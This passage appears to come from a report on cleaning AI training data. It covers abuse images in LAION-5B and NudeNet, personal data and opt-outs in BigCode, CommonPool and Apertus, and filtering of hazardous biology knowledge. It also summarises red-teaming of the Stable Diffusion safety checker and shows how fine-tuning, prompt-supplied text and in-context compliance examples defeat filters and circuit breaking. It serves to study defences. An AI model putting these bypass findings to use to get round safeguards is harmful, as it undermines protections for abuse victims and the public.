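The figure of 2,236 does not limit how much CSAM the dataset contained, though LAION calls it an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. It is an upper bound only on the matches with the lists from LAION's partners, and some of those matches may be dead links or may not point to illegal images. The lists hold only images that somebody had found by July 2024, and LAION compared exact hashes, so it would have missed a resized copy of a listed image.

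The new dataset comes in two versions:

| Version | What LAION removed besides the hash matches | Share of LAION-5B removed |
|---|---|---:|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | Images with an unsafe score above 0.95, if a keyword filter also found suspicious text | 1.1% (65 million) |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | The above, and all images with an unsafe score above 0.45 | 3.0% (176 million) |

LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the CSAM matches scored higher than that. The Stanford team's results alone could not have established this, because the team had searched mainly among high-scoring images, but LAION compared hashes across the whole dataset. Developers who filtered images using LAION's classifier labels, even with a lenient threshold, would therefore have kept most of the known CSAM out of their models. The research version still contains much lawful pornography because it keeps high-scoring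 images with innocuous captions. The other version removes most of it. Users of either version must state their affiliation and agree to research use.

People who hold an old copy can compare it with the new metadata and delete whatever the metadata no longer lists, without downloading everything again. The comparison does not reveal which links are illegal, because the few illegal ones are mixed with millions of harmless ones. As with The Stack, though, the repair depends on people who hold old copies making these deletions.

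Researchers use the repaired dataset. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, builds a new training set from it. But cleaning the data doesn't change the models already trained on the original, which Thiel considered the source of most of the harm. When he spoke to Hendrix at the end of 2023, he knew of no platform that had removed any of them.

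### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

The tools that detect sexual images also need training data, and collecting it carries the same risk. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) compares classifiers using NudeNet, which it describes as a 2019 dataset of images sorted into "safe", "sexy" and "nude". In 2025 investigators found CSAM in the dataset. Thorn states that NudeNet and LAION-5B together contained "thousands" of such images, but gives no separate count for NudeNet.

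The people who downloaded this collection were mostly trying to block sexual images, but Hany Farid, who helped to develop PhotoDNA, rejected that protective purpose as an excuse. In *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* he points out that the victims had almost certainly not agreed to this use of their images, and that hosting them exposes researchers to serious legal liability. The case is also worse than LAION's in one respect, because a collection selected for nudity will contain far more illegal images per million than a general crawl of the web. Checking it against hash lists is therefore more urgent, and its smaller size makes the check much easier.

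### What Stable Diffusion's developers filtered out

LAION let model developers choose a threshold for the unsafe score, and the developers of Stable Diffusion made very different choices from one version to the next. They trained the version 1 models on LAION-5B's English-language pairs and on two smaller subsets, one of high-resolution images and one of images that a model had rated as attractive. Axios reported in *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) that Stability AI, the company behind most versions, said it had filtered the data before training. Thiel says the first models' training data included the images LAION had labelled unsafe. Both statements can be true, because selecting images for resolution and attractiveness is also a kind of filtering.

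The thresholds for the later versions appear in Stability AI's own model cards:

| Version | Treatment of LAION's unsafe score in training |
|---|---|
| 1.x | No threshold |
| 2.0 (November 2022) | Removed images scoring above 0.1 |
| 2.1 (December 2022) | Continued from 2.0, first with the same threshold and then removing only images above 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.1 is much stricter than the 0.45 that LAION later used to remove most sexual images, and it also removes many harmless pictures, especially of people. Users complained that version 2.0 drew people badly. Within two weeks, Stability AI responded by releasing version 2.1, which was trained on images that the first filter had excluded. The new filter's threshold was 0.98, so it removed only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly sexual.

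*Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports results for versions 1.4 and 2.1 on 4,703 prompts from a standard test set, using a NudeNet classifier to count exposed body parts in the generated images. Between the two versions, the count fell from 295 to 154 for female breasts and from 23 to 14 for female genitals, but stayed at 6 for male genitals. The reduction cannot be attributed entirely to the filter, because version 2 also has a different text encoder, the component that processes the prompt.

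The counts are also rough. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector missed 21% of the nudity in real photographs, 25% in LAION images and 12% in generated images, even though the test set contained only clear cases.

Many users avoided the filtered versions and kept building on version 1.5, which the company Runway had released. Thiel estimated at the end of 2023 that probably thousands of models were based on it, many of them tuned to produce explicit content. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that publishes guidance on AI, still singled out version 1.5 as a uniquely high risk because its training data had included CSAM, and explicit images of adults alongside ordinary images of minors. Stability AI could only offer a safer alternative to version 1.5, which many people preferred because it was less filtered.

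### The output checker

The developers also shipped version 1 with a content filter that checks each generated image before the user sees it. They published the filter's code but did not document how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The checker turns the generated image *x* into a CLIP embedding *e*(*x*) and compares it with 17 stored embeddings *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each of which represents a forbidden concept. Every concept *i* has its own threshold *t*ᵢ. The checker blacks out the image if, for at least one concept,

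cos(*e*(*x*), *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ.

Three further embeddings stand for depictions of children. If the image comes close to any of these, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds. Suppose that a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and an image reaches a similarity of 0.19. Normally the image passes. If it also seems to show a child and the threshold drops to 0.18, the checker blocks it. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

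The developers had published the concepts as embeddings rather than words, explaining that they wanted to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the list by computing embeddings for many candidate words and looking for matches. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. None covers violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people. The stricter rule for children only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts, so a violent image of a child still passes the filter.

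The checker also blocks harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It rejected none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts. Since LAION's similarity cut-off, its unsafe score and this checker all depend on CLIP models, such a mistaken association could affect both which images are selected for the dataset and which outputs are blocked.

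Users can switch the checker off, as they can any filter shipped with open weights. For app developers who left it on, the missing documentation was the greater problem, because they could not tell from the release that violence needed a separate filter. Rando and colleagues concluded that removing sensitive content from the training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter.

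### Why a model can generate what it never saw

Removing every abuse image from the training data would not stop a model from producing new ones. An image generator learns what individual words contribute to a picture and can combine them in ways that no training image does. This is why Stable Diffusion can draw an astronaut on a horse. The same ability lets a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual activity combine the two.

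Before the Stanford study, many people assumed that this fully explained how models generated CSAM. Thiel writes that real abuse images in the training data do not necessarily change a model's output drastically but probably have some influence, and that repeated images may teach a model to reproduce particular victims. There is good reason to remove known CSAM even if models can still generate it, since training on the images harms the people in them again.

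To prevent a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer would have to remove at least one of the two from its training data. Removing all people is the most thorough option, but when OpenAI researchers trained a model that way, they could not get it to draw people, which makes such a model useless for most purposes. Removing adult sexual content is less drastic, but "sexually explicit" is hard to define, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still produce nudity after its developers filtered the training data this way. Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

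Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of images of children from training data in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting a child from an image, its caption or both. In a sample of 10,000 pictures of people, the most sensitive method detected 93.9% of those with a child. It also flagged 35% of those without one, so nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child. If 7% of LAION-5B's 2.3 billion English-language pairs show children, this method would miss about ten million of them.

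The researchers then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch, with and without the filter, on two datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. The filter discarded about 27% of each dataset. For legal and ethical reasons they could not test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Human raters judged whether each generated image showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

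Their measure of difficulty is the number of attempts a person needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is 20%, a person needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a filter reduces *r* to 2%, they need 149, which is still easy when each image takes seconds. A filter therefore has to bring the success rate very close to zero to stop a determined person.

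The filters fell far short of that. Creţu and colleagues needed at most 12 prompts to get the picture the filters were meant to prevent with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After a short round of fine-tuning to restore the missing concept, the filtered models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years. Fine-tuning could restore the concept even when the researchers simulated a perfect filter.

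Creţu and colleagues used glasses as a proxy for nudity, so the results for actual abuse images could differ in either direction. Their training sets were also small, which they argue makes their results optimistic, because a larger dataset filtered at the same rate would retain more images of children and the model would generalise better from them.

The filter also impaired harmless uses. Models trained without images of children had trouble drawing playgrounds and produced fewer young women when asked for "woman" or "mother". Removing adult content instead avoids these side effects and is probably the better choice for a general-purpose model, but fine-tuning remains a problem. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. They argue that a defence for open-weight models should make adapting a model about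 as much work as training a new one from scratch.

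## Removing personal data and honouring opt-out requests

Publishers of open datasets can remove personal data by running software that detects and masks names, passwords and similar details, or by deleting material when the person or website concerned asks. Detection protects people who do not know they are in the dataset, but it finds only the kinds of data it was designed to find. A request can cover anything, including a photograph that no detector would flag, but the person making it must first know about the dataset and find their own entry.

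### BigCode's detector

Personal data is hard to find in source code because programmers leave real passwords and access keys in files full of other random-looking strings. BigCode first tried regular expressions (search patterns for text of a fixed form) and commercial software. Hughes and colleagues report that neither met its requirements, so BigCode trained its own detector.

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal et al., 2023) describes how BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 code samples of about 50 lines each. BigCode chose 7,100 of the samples because simple tools had flagged something in them, which gave the workers more examples of rare items such as keys. The workers marked 22,950 items. BigCode checked 300 files by hand and found that the workers had caught 99% of email addresses but only 53% of secret ID numbers. About half of the items they had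 marked as IDs were wrong, so BigCode dropped that category.

BigCode then trained a small language model on two-thirds of the samples and tested it on the rest. The first version found only 53% of keys after training on just 171 examples of them. BigCode therefore used two earlier models to label another 18,000 files, keeping the keys and passwords they found only if a word such as "key" or "pwd" appeared shortly before. The results below compare the regular expressions with a model trained on these files before the original samples.

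| Type of data | Items in test | Detector: precision | Detector: recall | Regular expressions: precision | Regular expressions: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 1,742 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Names | 1,298 | 86.5% | 97.4% | – | – |
| IP addresses | 521 | 90.1% | 93.9% | 71.3% | 87.7% |
| Passwords | 148 | 70.9% | 96.0% | – | – |
| Keys | 118 | 62.4% | 80.8% | 3.6% | 49.2% |
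| Usernames | 346 | 52.2% | 74.8% | – | – |

BigCode reports a combined precision and recall score of 90% for its detector, but performance varies by type of data. The detector is hardly better than a search pattern at finding email addresses, which have a fixed form. It is far better than a search pattern at finding keys, but it still misses about one in five, and a single working key can let a stranger into an account. Nearly half of what it marks as usernames is something else, so BigCode left usernames in the code.

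Precision on the whole corpus is probably lower than in the table, since ordinary code contains less personal data than the samples did. BigCode noticed frequent false alarms and added rules to reduce them. For example, the software ignores supposed keys shorter than nine characters and names without a space, so a first name on its own stays in the data. The detector also could not reliably distinguish private email addresses from those that programmers had put in licence notices to get credit, and BigCode dropped the distinction.

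Masking replaces each item with a marker such as "name" or "password". BigCode published the masked text as StarCoderData, a separate dataset from The Stack. For its next model, BigCode reused the detector unchanged and also masked usernames, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). In scientific papers, it masked only email addresses.

### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode's search tool "Am I in The Stack" lets programmers check whether The Stack dataset includes their code, and they can then ask BigCode to remove it. A request takes effect in the next version. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode received nine requests before its first cut-off date, October 31, 2022. The requests covered 299 repositories, of which 161 had never been in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence. BigCode removed the other 138 from version 1.1 and left later requests for version 1.2.

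By the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data from version 1.2 of The Stack, 44 people had opted out. BigCode also excluded their repositories from a separate collection of code changes. That is very few people for a training set of some 300 million files and other items. Perhaps most programmers had no objection, but many surely had never heard of The Stack, and the count doesn't show how many fall into each group.

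### What the filters missed in CommonPool

The largest test of automatic cleaning is *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which audited CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion image links and captions. The DataComp project published the index in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. They ran a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs every detected face unless the user turns this off.

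In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the total. They used keywords and a Microsoft tool that detects personal data to search the captions and any text that software could read in the images. Many matches were false alarms, so they inspected the flagged images by hand.

The sample included images of credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Blurring faces does not remove personal data from captions, documents or the data that cameras embed in photographs. About 102,000 images in the sample carried location tags. In a subsample, 29% of these tags gave exact coordinates, and about 6% of the images with exact coordinates also carried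 a full name.

The researchers estimated totals for the whole dataset for two kinds of data, the first being résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they could match at least three details to a public profile or news item about a person of the same name. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Some of these people had listed a disability or their children's birth dates.

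The second estimate was of faces that the blurring missed. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where DataComp's detector had found none, and a check by hand confirmed 854 as human. Scaled up to the whole dataset,

(854 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images,

with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces are tiny, so many of the people would be hard to recognise from the face alone. DataComp's detector had found faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, which means that it overlooked only a few per cent of the pictures with people in them. In a dataset of this size, a few per cent is 100 million pictures.

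Both totals are probably too low. The text search was mostly in English, and the face count includes only what Amazon's detector picked up.

The people in these images can ask for removal through a search tool linked to the dataset's Hugging Face page, but they must first suspect that they are in the dataset. Asking the original website to delete a picture may not be enough, since 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION did not host them.

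Privacy laws differ on whether they protect personal data that anyone can see online. Hong and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers such data, while the laws of California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public themselves.

Children are the least likely to find themselves in a dataset. Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for some of them and found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION confirmed that some of the photographs came with sensitive details, which Human Rights Watch said made the children easy to trace, and LAION left the reported photographs out of Re-LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 5,900 images, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Nothing suggests that these were a random sample, so the rate at which it found children can't be applied to the rest, but Human Rights Watch is surely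 right that many more children remain.

### Apertus and its missing output filter

The most ambitious attempt to honour opt-outs in an open model is Apertus. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, and since 2023 a growing number have used it to turn away AI companies. Dataset builders normally apply these instructions, if at all, as they stood on the day of the crawl, so a site that objects today stays in every older snapshot.

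For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. In January 2025 they collected the robots.txt file of every site that still responded. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked content from all snapshots back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones, a modest loss for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

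The method treats a site as usable if its file cannot be obtained. It also lets only the website's operator opt out, and the operator may not be the person described on the site.

Apertus's developers masked personal data less thoroughly than BigCode did. They used regular expressions to mask email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but left in names, telephone numbers and home addresses. Because of false alarms, they masked nothing in code or mathematics, though much of their code came from StarCoderData, which BigCode had already masked.

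One safeguard withholds the training signal for an average of one token in 50, which interrupts the model's learning of any long passage word for word. In tests with extracts from old books, this prevented verbatim recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times. But a telephone number or email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the method offers less protection for the personal data that matters most here.

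The developers planned an output filter to cover people who asked for deletion after the release. In the original use policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on an open-source discussion forum, they promised a regularly updated file of hash values. Users would compare the model's output with the file and remove any personal data that matched. The policy "strongly" advised users to download and apply the file every six months. It also made each user an independent controller of any personal data, with their own responsibility under data protection law.

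The output filter does not seem to have been released. The model card for the first version, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, notes that no output filter is currently available, then advises downloading it. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. According to that version's card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers now intend to handle deletion requests instead by updating the filters on their training data and publishing new weights at least twice a year.

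Users have to accept the licence and use policy before they can download the model, but the card only "strongly" advises them to replace their weights every six months, and nothing in the files checks whether they do. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. The Hugging Face user andreasmartin offers one modified copy, *Apertus 1.5 8B (text-only conversion)*, and asks downloaders to accept the same use policy, but anyone who relies on that copy also depends on its maintainer to update it.

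Version 1.5 also shows how quickly opt-out lists go out of date. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives April 2026 as the cut-off for the training data, but the developers reused the robots.txt list from January 2025. The list therefore does not remove earlier pages from sites that began to block AI crawlers after that. The new version also accepts images, and its sources include a collection based on DataComp-1B (a selection from CommonPool) and another drawn from LAION. The summary mentions removal of personal data for one image collection, but not for these two.

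### Why removal does not reach copies or trained models

As with The Stack and LAION-5B, deleting an entry does not remove it from copies people already have. In an index of links, captions can also remain after the images become unavailable. About 2.7 million links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, but the sample still contained all their captions, including any names in them.

Datasets built from the original also keep the old contents. StarCoderData comes from version 1.2 of The Stack, so it reflects only the opt-outs that BigCode had processed by then. Apertus's developers trained on StarCoderData more than two years later, and opting out in the meantime did not remove a programmer's code from that dataset.

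A trained model does not store its training documents as separate entries that a developer could delete. Each example slightly changes a large number of weights, which many other examples also change. The model can still reproduce personal data, however. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion captions from its training data and got images almost identical to the originals. They also cite evidence that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorise more of what is left.

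Retraining from scratch without the data is the sure remedy. But training StarCoder's base model took BigCode about 320,000 hours of processor time, 400 times what it used to mask the entire dataset, so no developer will retrain for each request. For version 1.5 of Apertus, the developers continued training from the weights of version 1, which had been trained on the older data. The additional training may overwrite some of what the model memorised about a person who has since asked for deletion, but it isn't guaranteed to.

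## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data: methods and experiments

Refusal training leaves knowledge of dangerous subjects in a model's weights. Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text about those subjects from the data before training starts. If the filtering works, a user who gets past every refusal still receives no useful answer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most detailed public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2026). They trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, then tried to train the filtered models on the missing material. EleutherAI's shorter account of the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, notes that some companies mention filtering for safety, but none describes its method, how much it removed, or the effect.

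### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues chose which knowledge to remove with the help of WMDP-Bio, a public exam of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and bioterrorism. The facts it tests are harmless but close to what an attacker would need, so researchers use the exam as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its makers also released collections of 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which O'Brien and colleagues used as labelled examples to build a two-stage filter.

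The first stage is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the proxy papers. They dropped terms that were just as common in general biology and kept 6,178. Documents with two or more of these terms go on to the second stage. The rest, more than 90% of documents, stay in the corpus.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads the whole document. Its training set of 198,184 documents included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles, because a classifier trained only on papers might have missed the same facts in other formats. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it removes even documents it rates as very unlikely to be hazardous.

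O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and the filter removed only 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Running both the blocklist and the classifier throughout would add only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

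Most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine". On a test set, it flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets, even though targets made up more than a third of the set. In another version of the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both phases with a threshold of 0.5, and it removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase. If that is roughly the true share of relevant text, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed had little to do with biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, and EleutherAI concluded from the results that removing too little is the more common mistake.

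### What the filtered models could still answer

The models have 6.9 billion parameters each. A model can score well on multiple-choice questions by guessing from patterns in the options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of the exam, with 1,076 questions, in which the model is given each answer separately instead of a list of options. They counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

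| Filter | Proxy exam, options shown together | Proxy exam, options scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

EleutherAI's description of the filtered models as scoring close to random chance is true only when the answer options are scored separately. When the options were shown together, the weak filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the strong filter removed slightly less. Some of the remaining advantage may be a skill at answering multiple-choice questions that tests with three other models failed to expose. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models does not seem to come from the filtered models being less used to the format. When O'Brien and colleagues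 trained the models on nearly 100,000 extra practice questions on other subjects, both kinds of model improved by about two points and the gap stayed the same.

Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics, by less than two points, and the weak filter hardly changed them.

The unfiltered model was weak at biology, however. It scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice set, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65%. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full exam, to save their computing budget for the filtering experiments. The study therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model with limited capabilities.

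### Retraining a filtered model

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge after training. It trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's internal activity whenever harmful text comes up. If *h* is the original activity for a piece of harmful text and *h*′ the activity afterwards, the method aims for

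cos(*h*, *h*′) = 0,

so that the new activity has nothing in common with the old, while activity on harmless text stays as it was. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did better than filtering when the exam showed the options together and slightly worse when it did not.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, not chosen for its biology content, quickly made circuit breaking fail, while the filtered models' scores did not change. They then trained the models on the proxy papers used to write the exam questions, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken model soon matched the unfiltered one. The filtered models improved too, but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. They found no earlier study that had tested a safeguard of this kind for more than 3,000 steps, and most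 safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

The attack's 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the models were trained. Training one of these models took roughly 15,600 hours of processor time, so at the same efficiency the attack would take about nine hours. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can pay for that much computing, or ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount and that a few thousand more would cost very little.

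EleutherAI expects the shortage of suitable text to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP exam and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and EleutherAI guesses that an attacker's own collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Text on dangerous methods may also be harder to find than the published papers EleutherAI used. This would stop most hobbyists but hardly delay a state programme or a well-funded group with its own biologists. EleutherAI therefore uses the term "tamper-resistance" rather than "tamper-robustness", and hopes that resistance is enough against people who lack data.

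The protection does not extend to general behaviour, such as whether a model complies with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two small models built by Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on data cleaned of toxic and harmful text. After full fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, the two scored 0.55 and 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale of successful compliance. Putting examples of compliance in the prompt worked better on the cleaned model (0.85) than on the ordinary one (0.67). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help, which a model can learn from almost any text.

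The researchers also tried adding false information on top of filtering. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the proxy papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the final training phase. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and the models sometimes did better on the exam afterwards, perhaps because the extra biological vocabulary helped them guess.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

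A model can still use information in its prompt that was filtered out of its training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of the proxy papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

This matters because people increasingly run models as agents that search the web and read what they find. Putting the abstract in the prompt amounts to a search that always returns the right page, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. Still, anyone can attach a search tool to an open-weight model.

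With circuit breaking added, a filtered model answered poorly even when the abstract was in its prompt. But fine-tuning on the proxy papers and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination tested. Since circuit breaking is easy to remove, an open-weight publisher cannot rely on it to stop a filtered model from using hazardous information in a prompt. EleutherAI sees a use for this ability in hosted models, where a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive science for trusted users only.

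### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported similar work at Anthropic in the same month that *Deep Ignorance* first appeared. It targeted a wider range of information, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a filter meant to be more selective, removing harmful documents but keeping the surrounding science.

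Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding documents containing hazardous knowledge, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a judgement. They had no labelled examples, so they had a model write harmful and harmless texts for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a combined precision and recall score of 0.96, but checking a whole corpus with it would have cost too much. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. When they used the small model to select documents and Claude to confirm them, a language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than an unfiltered one. They suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real web pages. A filter's score on a test set may therefore not predict its effect on the model, which gives other developers reason to be wary of choosing a filter by that score.

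With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic gives this as a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Filtering at that threshold had a real but small effect, and the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in natural science, code, prose or general knowledge at the same threshold. They left fine-tuning for later work, so the study provides little evidence about open-weight models.

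### Filtering single words

A model can learn from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from occasional quotations. Removing every page that contains such a passage also removes a great deal of harmless text, but keeping the pages leaves the knowledge in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford address this by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

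The experiments tested whether a model could lose medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of the neighbouring field of biology. A classifier marks each medical token in the corpus. The developer can then let the model read the marked tokens without learning to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker so that the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced biology ability less than filtering out whole documents did. Replacing the tokens had the greater effect.

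Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with size. Suppose that a filtered model trained with computing budget *C* predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller budget *C*′. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*′.

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token replacement. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing.

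The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learns from a filtered corpus. An attacker does not have to do 7,000 times as much work, because the attacker trains on concentrated medical text. When Rathi and Radford ran that attack on the largest models, the model trained with token replacement needed about 13 times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Token replacement is therefore clearly better than document filtering, since the attacker needs roughly nine times as much text to undo it. With every method, larger models caught up after training on a smaller share of their original budget.

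Rathi and Radford found that the classifier's labelling errors weaken the filter considerably. A poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold, which would remove more harmless text, and used enough compute for training.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the documents that filtering removes to make the model worse at the subject they cover. Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, and like Rathi and Radford they chose medicine as the target.

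They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. Training then proceeds as usual on the rest, with an interruption every 50 steps. An ordinary step changes the weights *θ* to reduce the model's error *L* in predicting the next token, and a suppression step changes them to increase its error on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the optimiser's adjustments, the two steps are

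ordinary: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*; kept text)

suppression: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη* ∇*L*(*θ*; removed text),

where *η* is the size of an ordinary step and *c* makes the suppression step three to five times larger. Researchers who had tried the second step on finished models found that it tends to damage them generally. Glarou and Jaggi found much less damage when they mixed it into training, perhaps because the ordinary steps keep repairing everything except medicine.

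They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. In this experiment, they applied RMU in addition to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
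| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

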